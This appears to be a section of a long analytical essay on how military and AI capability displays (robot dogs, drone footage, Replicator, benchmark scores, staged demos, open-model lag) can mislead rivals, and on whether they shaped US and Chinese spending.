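Younten's evidence supports a weaker claim than his conclusion that the robots are now standing doctrine and "a present operational reality". For the 77th Group Army, he cites a single brigade's drill in February 2026. For the 76th, his evidence includes a Chinese media report about plans to give the robots to several brigades. An event in Tibet in April 2026, where a robot carried a loudspeaker-like weapon on its back, was a field evaluation. None of this shows how many robots a brigade has or whether it uses them outside exercises. The batteries last less than five hours, and Younten cites research finding that many regular units lack the skill and confidence to use autonomous systems.

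He also acknowledges that all his primary sources are Chinese state media and official military accounts, which may reflect deliberate information campaigns. The robot dogs are unlikely to be wholly fake, since many are a commercial model that the Chinese company Unitree sells in large numbers, but their military value is in doubt.

Much of the robot footage appeared on Chinese social media, so its audience is partly domestic, but some of it is plainly for foreigners. China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) presents a "Robot Warriors" video in English, on a page with links to X and Facebook, which China blocks. An American analyst has already urged Taiwan to build layered defences against armed "robot wolves", according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan needs layered defenses against China's 'robot wolves'* (2026). As for intent, the Chinese deception doctrine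 that Ryan and Singer describe is aimed at enemy commanders, and no published document applies it to parades or television.

### Replicator

The United States publicised a drone force before building it. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon presented Replicator as an answer to China's military buildup, and Hicks said she wanted Chinese leaders to decide each morning that this was not the day for aggression.

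By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had delivered hundreds of drones. T. S. Allen, who directed this part of the programme until that summer, said that thousands more were on contract and still coming off the assembly line (DefenseScoop, *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative*, 2025). He also said that the goal had been on track when he left (Maher, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, 2025). The Pentagon had promised "multiple thousands" of drones. If that means at least 2,000 and "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, it delivered less than half of what it had promised. According to Responsible Statecraft, reporters also found glitches in the systems and trouble integrating them.

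The Pentagon publicised its goal, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number of weapons delivered is secret. By May 2024 the Pentagon had publicly named only one of the weapons, a small attack drone called the Switchblade 600, according to Janes. Some members of Congress complained that they could not get information either. The secrecy makes a shortfall harder for Beijing to measure, but it also hides the result from the people who pay for the programme.

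Replicator looks more like a missed deadline than a bluff. The Pentagon had about $500 million for it in fiscal 2024, requested the same amount again, and signed real contracts. Officials also wanted to show a domestic audience that the Pentagon could buy things quickly, and supporters now defend the programme mainly on those grounds. A Chinese planner who took the announcement literally would have expected too many American drones too soon. That would make Replicator at most an accidental and short-lived decoy, since the Pentagon has continued the work under a new name with larger drones.

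### AI pilots

American tests of AI-flown fighters have also drawn attention. In August 2020, an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulated dogfight. The program had perfect information about the pilot's position, which a real aircraft would not have. In September 2023, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in close-range manoeuvres against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board who could take over. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while AI flew it.

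These flights were real and a considerable step up from the simulator. But the Pentagon did not say which aircraft won, and close-range dogfights are a small part of modern air combat. It did disclose the main limitation, the use of safety pilots. Kendall wanted Congress to fund a large fleet of uncrewed fighters, so the publicity was probably aimed more at Congress than at Beijing.

### An Iranian fighter that could not fly

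Iran's Qaher-313 is the clearest fake among recent displays. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad unveiled it as a stealth fighter in February 2013. Aviation specialists quickly noticed that the cockpit was too small for the pilot, the air intakes were too small for a powerful enough jet engine, and the nose had no room for a useful radar. An Iranian site then published a picture of the aircraft over Mount Damavand, and bloggers matched the background to a stock photograph. A later version taxied along a runway in 2017, and Iranian officials have since talked about turning the design into a drone.

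Iran unveiled the Qaher-313 fighter during the annual celebrations of the 1979 revolution, so Iranians were probably the main audience. There is no sign that Israel, Saudi Arabia or the United States spent anything because of it. The Qaher-313 failed as a threat because foreign experts could study clear photographs of it within hours, but they could not examine a swarm's software that way.

### Videos that leave out the misses

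Footage of real attacks can mislead even when none of it is faked. Armies post their hits and rarely their misses, so the clips are a biased sample. If two forces post the same share of their hits, one that flies 1,000 missions and hits half the time produces as many clips as one that flies 10,000 missions and hits one time in twenty. Nobody can work out a force's hit rate from the clips without knowing how many missions it flew.

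Strike footage raised the reputation of the Turkish TB2 drone in 2020. During its autumn war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan posted film of exploding Armenian vehicles almost daily, and many viewers concluded that the TB2 had made tanks obsolete. Later assessments gave more credit to Azerbaijani artillery, which drones often guided, and to Israeli-made drones that dive into their targets, and stressed that Armenia's air defences were mostly old. In early 2022 Ukraine used TB2s successfully against disorganised Russian columns, but within months better-organised Russian air defences had largely confined them to reconnaissance. Azerbaijan used the footage to raise morale at home and lower it in Armenia, and Turkey's drone maker gained a great deal of free advertising. These benefits did not depend on any rival misspending in response.

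Better figures exist for first-person-view (FPV) drones in Ukraine, small craft that a pilot steers into the target through video goggles.

| Weapon and measure | Reported success |
|---|---|
| FPV drones, one Ukrainian team, missions flown | 43% |
| The same team, including missions it had to decline | 20–30% |
| FPV drones on both sides, recorded hits | 20–40% |
| Ukrainian long-range drones | 10–12% |
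| Russian Shahed long-range drones | 3–5% |

In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, describes his six months on a drone team. Roughly a quarter of the team's drones had faults that kept them from taking off. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of its flights, and in about 10% the drone hit the target but did not explode. He says the impressive clips, such as one of a drone flying through the open back hatch of an infantry fighting vehicle, show rare exceptions. Most of the team's missions were against targets that another weapon had already hit, and only a single-digit percentage were precision strikes that no other weapon could have made.

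His sample is one team in one sector, but other evidence is in the same range. Robert Brovdi, the commander of a Ukrainian drone regiment, gave the 20–40% figure in Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces*. Ukraine's defence minister counted 819,737 successful, video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*. Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month that year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. That is at least 2.4 million in total, or about one hit for every three drones. The true rate for FPV drones is probably lower, because the count includes strikes by reusable bombers, which can score many hits each.

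Long-range drones do worse, and their success rates change quickly. The estimates in the table come from unnamed sources quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *More effective than Shaheds* (2026), who may overstate their own side's success. A British study reported by dev.ua found that when Ukraine sends 100 to 150 drones at a well-defended target, about 10 get through, or 7–10%. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* describes a Ukrainian drone that surprised Russian defences in late 2024, but whose success rate then fell steeply over a long period before showing signs of recovery. Footage from its first months would have overstated how well it performed the following year.

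These weapons are still useful despite their low hit rates. Jajcay estimates that an FPV mission costs about $500, so at his team's 43% hit rate, each hit costs less than $1,200. He also accepts that drones of all kinds probably cause 60 to 70% of casualties in the war. The footage misleads by making each drone look reliable and precise, when much of the damage comes from the number of drones used.

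Ukraine films its strikes so that commanders can check results and units can earn points for confirmed hits, which they exchange for equipment. The best clips also help to raise money and keep up morale. No published document suggests that Ukraine wants to mislead Russian planners with the footage, and Russian troops see the misses for themselves. Ukraine's friends are easier to mislead because they mostly see the clips. Jajcay said that he would probably advise NATO countries against buying FPV drones and would put well-supplied mortars first, since a mortar shell costs less than $100 and can't be jammed. His advice also covered drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed either, but he noted that they cost about twice as much as radio-controlled ones and are said to be even harder to fly.

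## AI demonstrations and benchmark scores

AI companies stage most of their displays for customers and investors. OpenAI and Anthropic had a particular reason to impress them in September 2026, when both were preparing share sales that could break records, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). They had to convince Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous.

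Demonstrations and benchmark scores can overstate or understate a developer's capabilities. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published results in 2026 that put it about two months behind the best American models, while American government testers estimated the gap at about eight months. But the leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, so a rival that relies on public scores can underestimate them.

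Companies also influence who sees a new model first. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complained that enthusiasts got an advance look at OpenAI's model and sceptics did not. He called this sound marketing that often misleads. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI faced allegations about paid influencers when it launched the model.

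### Questions the model has seen before

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the internet, so it may include a benchmark's published questions and answers. A model can then score well by remembering the answers. Testers call this contamination and guard against it with held-out tests, whose questions the developer has not seen.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K, a popular public test, with their scores on about 1,000 new problems written to match it. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, and models that were better at reproducing GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops. The strongest models of the time showed little sign of this.

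The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates Chinese models with held-out tests. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published these results, among others.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
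| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Held out | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | Mostly held out | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | From a university platform | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek V4 was 6 or 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the two public tests and 33 or 34 points behind on the two held-out ones. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would differences in difficulty. Strong models all score around 90% or more on GPQA-Diamond, which leaves little room for a gap, and rewriting a whole program is probably harder than fixing one bug. DeepSeek V4 also did badly on hacking challenges that CAISI took from an existing university platform, so unfamiliar questions can't be the whole explanation.

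DeepSeek's figures were accurate, and CAISI reproduced its score on GPQA-Diamond. The company misled mostly by choosing which tests to report. On those tests, DeepSeek V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on the tests CAISI had committed to in advance, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI combines tests using a method from school examinations. It assumes that a model with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its published scale, each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 got 800 and GPT-5.5 got 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than twelve times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.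 CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, and a different choice of fields would change the gap.

A government test can be a capability display too. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and when it published an earlier DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. But CAISI also called DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found it cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. An agency that only wanted to belittle DeepSeek would probably have left out those findings.

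Some benchmarks are faulty. The research group Epoch AI reviewed several in October 2026. It verified one, called three flawed and had too little information to judge another four, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A faulty test can mark right answers wrong, so it can understate a model's ability.

### The best of many runs

An AI model often gives different answers to the same question. In the tests behind *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), only 79% of single runs gave the same verdict in all three repetitions. Averaging the repetitions removed most of this noise, and the models ranked in almost the same order on held-out tasks as on public ones. A carefully run benchmark can therefore be quite trustworthy, but its scores become less so when a company reports only its best attempt.

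*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing its Llama 4 models. Some developers could test many versions there and publish only the results they liked. If all 27 had been equally good, luck alone would have put the best score about two standard errors above its true level.

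*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a benchmark score depends on how success is counted. It used 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The same models can therefore look perfect or noticeably unreliable without anyone misreporting a result. These questions were harder for AI than most easy questions, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of five models had answered wrong.

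A developer demonstrating a cyberattack has even more room to select which attempt to show. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven attempts out of ten. A film of Kimi K3's one success would look much like a film of one of theirs. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 96% chance in thirty, so almost any developer with such a model could film a success.

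One success in ten could still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it can't show how often repeated attempts would succeed against a real company. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, so their results measure what the models can do rather than what the public can get them to do.

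### Fitting the set-up to the test

A model is usually tested inside a harness, software that passes information to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A better harness can raise the score a great deal without any change to the model.

The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games with unstated rules and goals that the player has to work out by trying things. The score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with people playing for the first time. According to *VISTA* (2026), the organisers set the human standard for each level at the upper-median number of actions among first-time players who completed it. A score of 100% therefore means matching a fairly ordinary beginner who managed to finish. That is still impressive, since the best models scored under 1% when the test appeared in March 2026.

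In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. With an adapter made for OpenAI's models, Astra scored 99.9%, the figure OpenAI highlighted in its announcement (EconoTimes, 2026). ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026).

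In November the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted set-up and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The standard score had risen by nearly eight points in two months, while the adapted score had already been close to 100%. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up. Someone who saw only the 100% would rank OpenAI's model first, but it scored lower than Anthropic's when both used the standard set-up.

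Both scores are accurate, and a rival would need both. The standard score is fairer for comparing models. The adapted score may better indicate what a well-funded owner could get out of a model, because an army or an intelligence agency would also build software around it. However, the adapter's success in small games doesn't show that engineers could do as much for a messier task, where they can't check every action against a known goal.

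### Staged and remote-controlled demonstrations

Google launched its Gemini model in December 2023 with a video in which someone seemed to talk to it while it watched them draw, move objects and make hand gestures. Google had given the model still pictures and written prompts. In one scene Gemini seemed to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from the gestures alone, but according to Google's account of how it made the video, the prompt included a hint that it was a game. In the video's description, Google disclosed only that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers.

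At a company event in October 2024, Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots mixed with guests and served drinks. News organisations soon reported that staff were remotely controlling much of what the robots did. As with the Chinese swarm videos, viewers could not tell how much of the behaviour came from software.

Both displays misled people, but only for a few days. By 2025 Google's phone app could discuss live video from the camera, so the Gemini film, much like the mock-up drones in Beijing, showed a capability before it was ready. Neither company had any obvious reason to care how a foreign ministry spent its money.

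### How far behind the open models are

Most of China's best AI models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Analysts often express the gap between them and the best closed models, which are mostly American, as a lag in months. This makes a complicated comparison sound simple, and the published figures differ a good deal.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took each open model's score on an index of general ability and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch AI measured hacking ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open model at the level of closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months in July, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026)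 put the general lag at about four months in September.

| Source | Open model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including held-out tests | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Several | General ability and length of tasks | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
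| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | About 3 months |

Raschka's estimate of a three-month lag and Epoch AI's of six or seven months differ partly because Raschka measured general ability and Epoch AI measured hacking. Epoch AI also measured a different model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, because it published its figure in October, before Moonshot, another Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, but the lag grew to 93 days over the next 29 because no better open model appeared.

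Open models may not always lag more in hacking. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good overall as an American model from December 2025, but matched one from February 2026 at hacking. The British testers found that it matched a February 2026 model on short hacking problems but a November 2025 model on long simulated attacks.

Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the model, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). A hacking test on the released version would therefore understate what Moonshot can do.

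Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one set of benchmarks for all models, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular period. A test that challenged models two years ago may be too easy to separate today's, so a lagging model can seem to have caught up. Because progress is faster now, a three-month lag also represents more improvement in 2026 than it did in 2023, so a shrinking lag does not prove that the gap in ability is shrinking.

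The right estimate for a government depends on the decision it has to make. A ministry worried about criminals using downloaded software should look at hacking scores for open models. A ministry trying to estimate what a rival state's best laboratory can do privately gets only a lower limit from any of these figures.

### What the laboratories hold back

All the lags in the table are between models that outsiders can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. OpenAI said in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, and that it would at first limit the model's strongest abilities in that area to trusted testers. An ordinary customer who tested Astra's hacking would have seen weaker abilities than OpenAI knew the model had.

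Companies have good reasons to withhold AI models. They may want time to find dangerous behaviour, they do not want to help criminals or competitors, and some models cost too much to offer widely. These motives differ from a state's motive for feigning weakness in Slantchev's model, but withholding can mislead a rival in the same way. A ministry that treats the best public score as the limit of American ability will prepare for a weaker opponent than it faces.

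The two errors can also occur together. If a Chinese company chooses flattering tests and an American company keeps its best model private, the gap between them will look smaller in public scores than it is. An American official might then ask for more money to stay ahead than the real gap justifies, while a Chinese official might think China has nearly caught up.

### Displays that a rival can check

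A rival that doubts a display can sometimes test the capability for itself. When a company releases a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run any test on it, as often as they like. A company can't release the weights of a model it doesn't have. Releasing them also gives competitors the model, which makes open weights close to a costly signal.

Access to a model on the company's own computers is useful, but it is weaker evidence than released weights because the company can change the model without telling anyone. Franzen reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already scored Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro by late October, so Maier's claim at the time that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until the weights came out was too strong.

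A competition can require winners to make their results checkable. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), all the winning entries in the ARC Prize's 2026 contest are open source and run without an internet connection, so anyone who doubts a result can run the program. The best entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25% on private questions, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

Mathematical proofs are even easier to check if they are written in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI did this with its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Earlier failed attempts don't matter, because one correct proof is enough to show that a theorem is true, whereas one successful drone flight out of ten is a poor record. But it is hard to tell from a proof what it cost or how much human help the AI had, so a proof is better evidence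 of what an AI has achieved than of how easily it could do the same again.

Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what the headline implies, as the cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks published in July, one on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. According to Green, the HAWK attack is extremely easy to check because it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anyone Anthropic sent the code to could see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was a subtler speed-up, and checking it needs either expert attention or a formal proof with a carefully worded theorem.

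### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not name any algorithm, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

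Without the dates and methods, a rival can't tell how long the companies have had models this capable, check the claim or repeat the work. The companies showed a result while hiding how they got it, as Holmes recommended for secret weapons. But unlike the owner of a secret weapon, they wanted everyone to repair the weakness.

Both companies had a motive to exaggerate, because they were seeking investors and a model that breaks encryption is a powerful advertisement. But they took some risks that a bluffer would probably avoid. They reported the findings to the US government, which employs some of the world's best codebreakers and could expose a false claim. They also brought forward their own switch to newer encryption, from several years away to the first half of 2027, which will take money and effort. And they signed the same statement despite being fierce competitors.

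Governments have backed the claim. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American codebreaking, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, in a joint notice with two other federal bodies, it said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. They are compatible if the weaknesses are serious but hard to exploit, but a foreign ministry deciding how much to spend would still not know which notice to give more weight.

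Britain's cybersecurity agency then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). It too saw no immediate threat. The agency has its own cryptographers and nothing to sell, so its judgment is more credible than the companies' claims. But it learned of the findings from the US government, and the Chinese or Russian government could suspect that the two allies had coordinated their statements.

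A rival government deciding whether to act on the companies' statement would have an unusually easy decision. The US government has already published standards for replacement encryption that protects against future quantum computers, and the companies say the new weaknesses do not affect it. Any state that expects quantum computers to work eventually has to switch anyway. If the statement turned out to be exaggerated, a rival that believed it would have switched some years early, perhaps losing only the extra cost of hurrying. If the statement is accurate and the rival ignores it, anyone who finds the same mathematics may be able to read the rival's secrets.

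## Spending decisions that followed AI and drone displays

Podvig could trace Soviet decisions almost meeting by meeting because Vitalii Kataev had kept his notes. Historians have nothing similar for Chinese AI plans or recent Pentagon budgets, and work mostly from public announcements by governments and companies. The dates of these announcements are still useful, because money promised before a display can't have been a response to it.

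### AlphaGo and the Chinese plan of 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Se-dol 4–1 at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Less than two months later China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which set a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030. Its targets for the core AI industry's output were 150 billion yuan in 2020 and 1 trillion yuan in 2030. The plan gave no total for state spending.

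Some foreign analysts called AlphaGo's success China's "Sputnik moment", and it impressed Chinese officers. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles on military AI from 1988 to 2022. The most cited and most downloaded of them explains how AlphaGo works and what it might mean for military command. Its co-author Hu Xiaofeng, of the Chinese military's National Defence University, also warned in 2016 about falling behind in this field: "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up."

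Other American events alarmed the same people at about the same time. The study dates the rise in Chinese interest to 2015 and 2016, and also stresses the "Third Offset" and two White House reports on AI in 2016. The Third Offset, which the Pentagon announced in late 2014, was a strategy for keeping the American military ahead through new technology. Some analysts found the Chinese plan so similar to the White House reports that they described China as carrying out America's strategy. If Chinese officials copied the reports, the reports probably influenced them more than the board game did.

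China had also begun making AI policy before Lee lost. In July 2015 the State Council named AI as one of eleven priorities in its "Internet Plus" policy. In May 2016 four government agencies issued a three-year AI plan that aimed for a market of about 100 billion yuan. They are unlikely to have written all of it in the two months after the match. Ke's defeat probably came too late to have much influence on the 2017 plan.

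AlphaGo most likely helped officials who already had plans by getting politicians and the public interested in AI. AlphaGo wasn't a decoy, because it really could play Go that well and DeepMind had no evident interest in China's budget. It could still mislead anyone who took skill at a game with fixed rules as a sign of skill in war. In 2022, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, two writers in the Chinese sample, warned against basing military reform on "a vague understanding of AI prospects and maximized imagination". Few others in the sample were as cautious, though a search for titles containing both "intelligent" and "military" would mostly find enthusiasts.

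Americans then used the Chinese plan to argue for new US funding. Allen warned in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* that the United States might lose its lead in AI research without it. According to the South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, people called the plan a new Sputnik moment for Washington. But the plan only stated ambitions and did not demonstrate any new capability.

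### DeepSeek and American policy

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to match American ones with far less computing power. Investors feared that efficient models would reduce demand for chips, and on 27 January Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, 2026). President Trump called it a wake-up call (Hendrycks and Schmidt, *A Cold War Model for AI*, 2025).

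| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 January | Microsoft says it will spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its current fiscal year |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 21 January | OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years |
| 24 January | Meta says it will invest $60–65 billion during the year |
| 27 January | Nvidia's share price collapses |
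| February | Vice President Vance tells a Paris summit that he has come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety |
| April | The government blocks sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China |
| May | The Commerce Department cancels a Biden-era rule on chip exports |
| July | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, and the government agrees to allow H20 sales again |

The largest spending promises in the table came before the share price fell. Stargate and Meta's budget were announced only a few days after R1's release, too short a time to plan spending on that scale. American companies were already investing heavily because they expected customers.

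DeepSeek led investors to conclude that the world would need fewer chips, but American officials, as Liu and Widder describe, argued that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build data centres and power supplies. The investors' view did not last, and by July Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion, well above its value before its shares fell.

Commentators often said DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million, and this price was the most misleading part of the display. It covered only the final training run of V3, the model on which R1 was based, at assumed rental prices for the chips. DeepSeek had said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people ignored this. There is no sign that the company wanted to influence American budgets.

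Washington's policy had other sources too. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In an interview published by Fudan University, Cai Cuihong says technology competition widened steadily over three administrations. According to NIPP (2026), a think tank, the Commerce Department said the cancelled rule would have "stifled American innovation". NIPP treats the cancellation as part of the new administration's general turn towards speed. In a discussion published by Brookings, *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, Edelman said that for the United States the race looked more like a justification that officials added to their policies afterwards.

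Companies had been encouraging that justification for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restricting American innovation would let Chinese companies pull ahead. On 21 January 2025, six days before the fall in Nvidia's shares, the training data supplier Scale AI ran a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win the AI war.

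Liu and Widder think claims about a race are self-reinforcing, because officials use them to authorise spending and restrictions, then cite what follows as proof of the race. DeepSeek trained R1 on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls, and a House committee took the model's success as a reason for tighter controls. If DeepSeek had failed, officials could have said the controls were working and should stay. DeepSeek probably made some arguments in Washington easier to win, but none of the sums in the table can be traced to it.

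### Drone purchases after Ukraine

In June 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026. On 10 July Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to buy small drones and train with them much faster. He wrote in a memo that drones had caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine and that America's adversaries were making millions of cheap ones every year. In December the Pentagon announced a programme worth about $1 billion. It planned to start with 30,000 attack drones in 2026 at about $5,000 each, and eventually to order 150,000 at about $2,300 each.

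Unlike the AI cases, this one includes an official order that names the foreign example. But Hegseth cited casualties, not video clips, and his claim was close to the 60–70% share that even Jajcay, a critic of these drones, accepts. American officers also have better sources on Ukraine than social media. The footage may have helped persuade Congress and the public, but a military that buys drones because they cause most of the casualties is not responding to a misleading display.

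China gave the Pentagon a reason to buy drones even without the war in Ukraine. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025) lists drones among the most urgent industrial investments because the United States has to compete with Chinese mass production. The Pentagon had announced Replicator for the same reason two years before Hegseth's memo. American drone makers also wanted orders, since Chinese firms dominate the market for small drones. Scharre (2026) called the conflict with Iran America's first experience of a new era in which cheap drones help weaker adversaries. That conflict is more likely to affect later budgets than to have affected the decisions of 2025.

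The purchases could still be a poor bargain. If American drones hit their targets 43% of the time, as those of Jajcay's team did, each hit would cost about $11,600 at the starting price and $5,300 at the later one, compared with less than $1,200 for his team. The Pentagon would be paying the extra money largely to build an industry that does not depend on Chinese parts, and it knows the price. It would be misallocating money only if it had overestimated the hit rate and would have bought something else had it known the true rate.

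### American claims and Chinese investment

Some Chinese investments that look like responses to Stargate came before it. China set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan in January 2025, a few days before the American announcement. Its programme to build data centres in the energy-rich west began in early 2022, according to Washington Examiner's *Energy, infrastructure, and America’s hidden arms race with China* (2026), months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud computing and AI in February 2025, a month after Stargate was announced. But Alibaba rents out computing power, and Chinese businesses were then rushing to use DeepSeek's models, so DeepSeek's display may have influenced Alibaba more than Stargate did.

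Stargate prompted at least one Chinese recommendation to spend more. In *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示*, a paper written for a science ministry project, Li and Yang (2025) describe Stargate as a significant challenge to China. They expect tighter technology restrictions and fiercer competition for markets and talent, and recommend more research funding among many other measures. Stargate's backers had not yet raised most of the promised $500 billion, so a planner who treated that sum as settled would have overestimated the project. But Li and Yang work for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a large recipient of research money, and might well have asked for more anyway.

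Alvin Graylin says on CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that the United States spends over $1 trillion a year on AI and China $50–80 billion. By his figures, the United States spends at least twelve times as much as China, whose total would be less than half a percent of its economic output. If American claims about AI were meant to provoke Chinese overspending, they have had little effect.

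But American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, so low spending does not show that China disbelieves the claims. The spending total may also be incomplete. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will conceal its strengths and weaknesses, and will concentrate its scarce chips in clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one laboratory can keep up.

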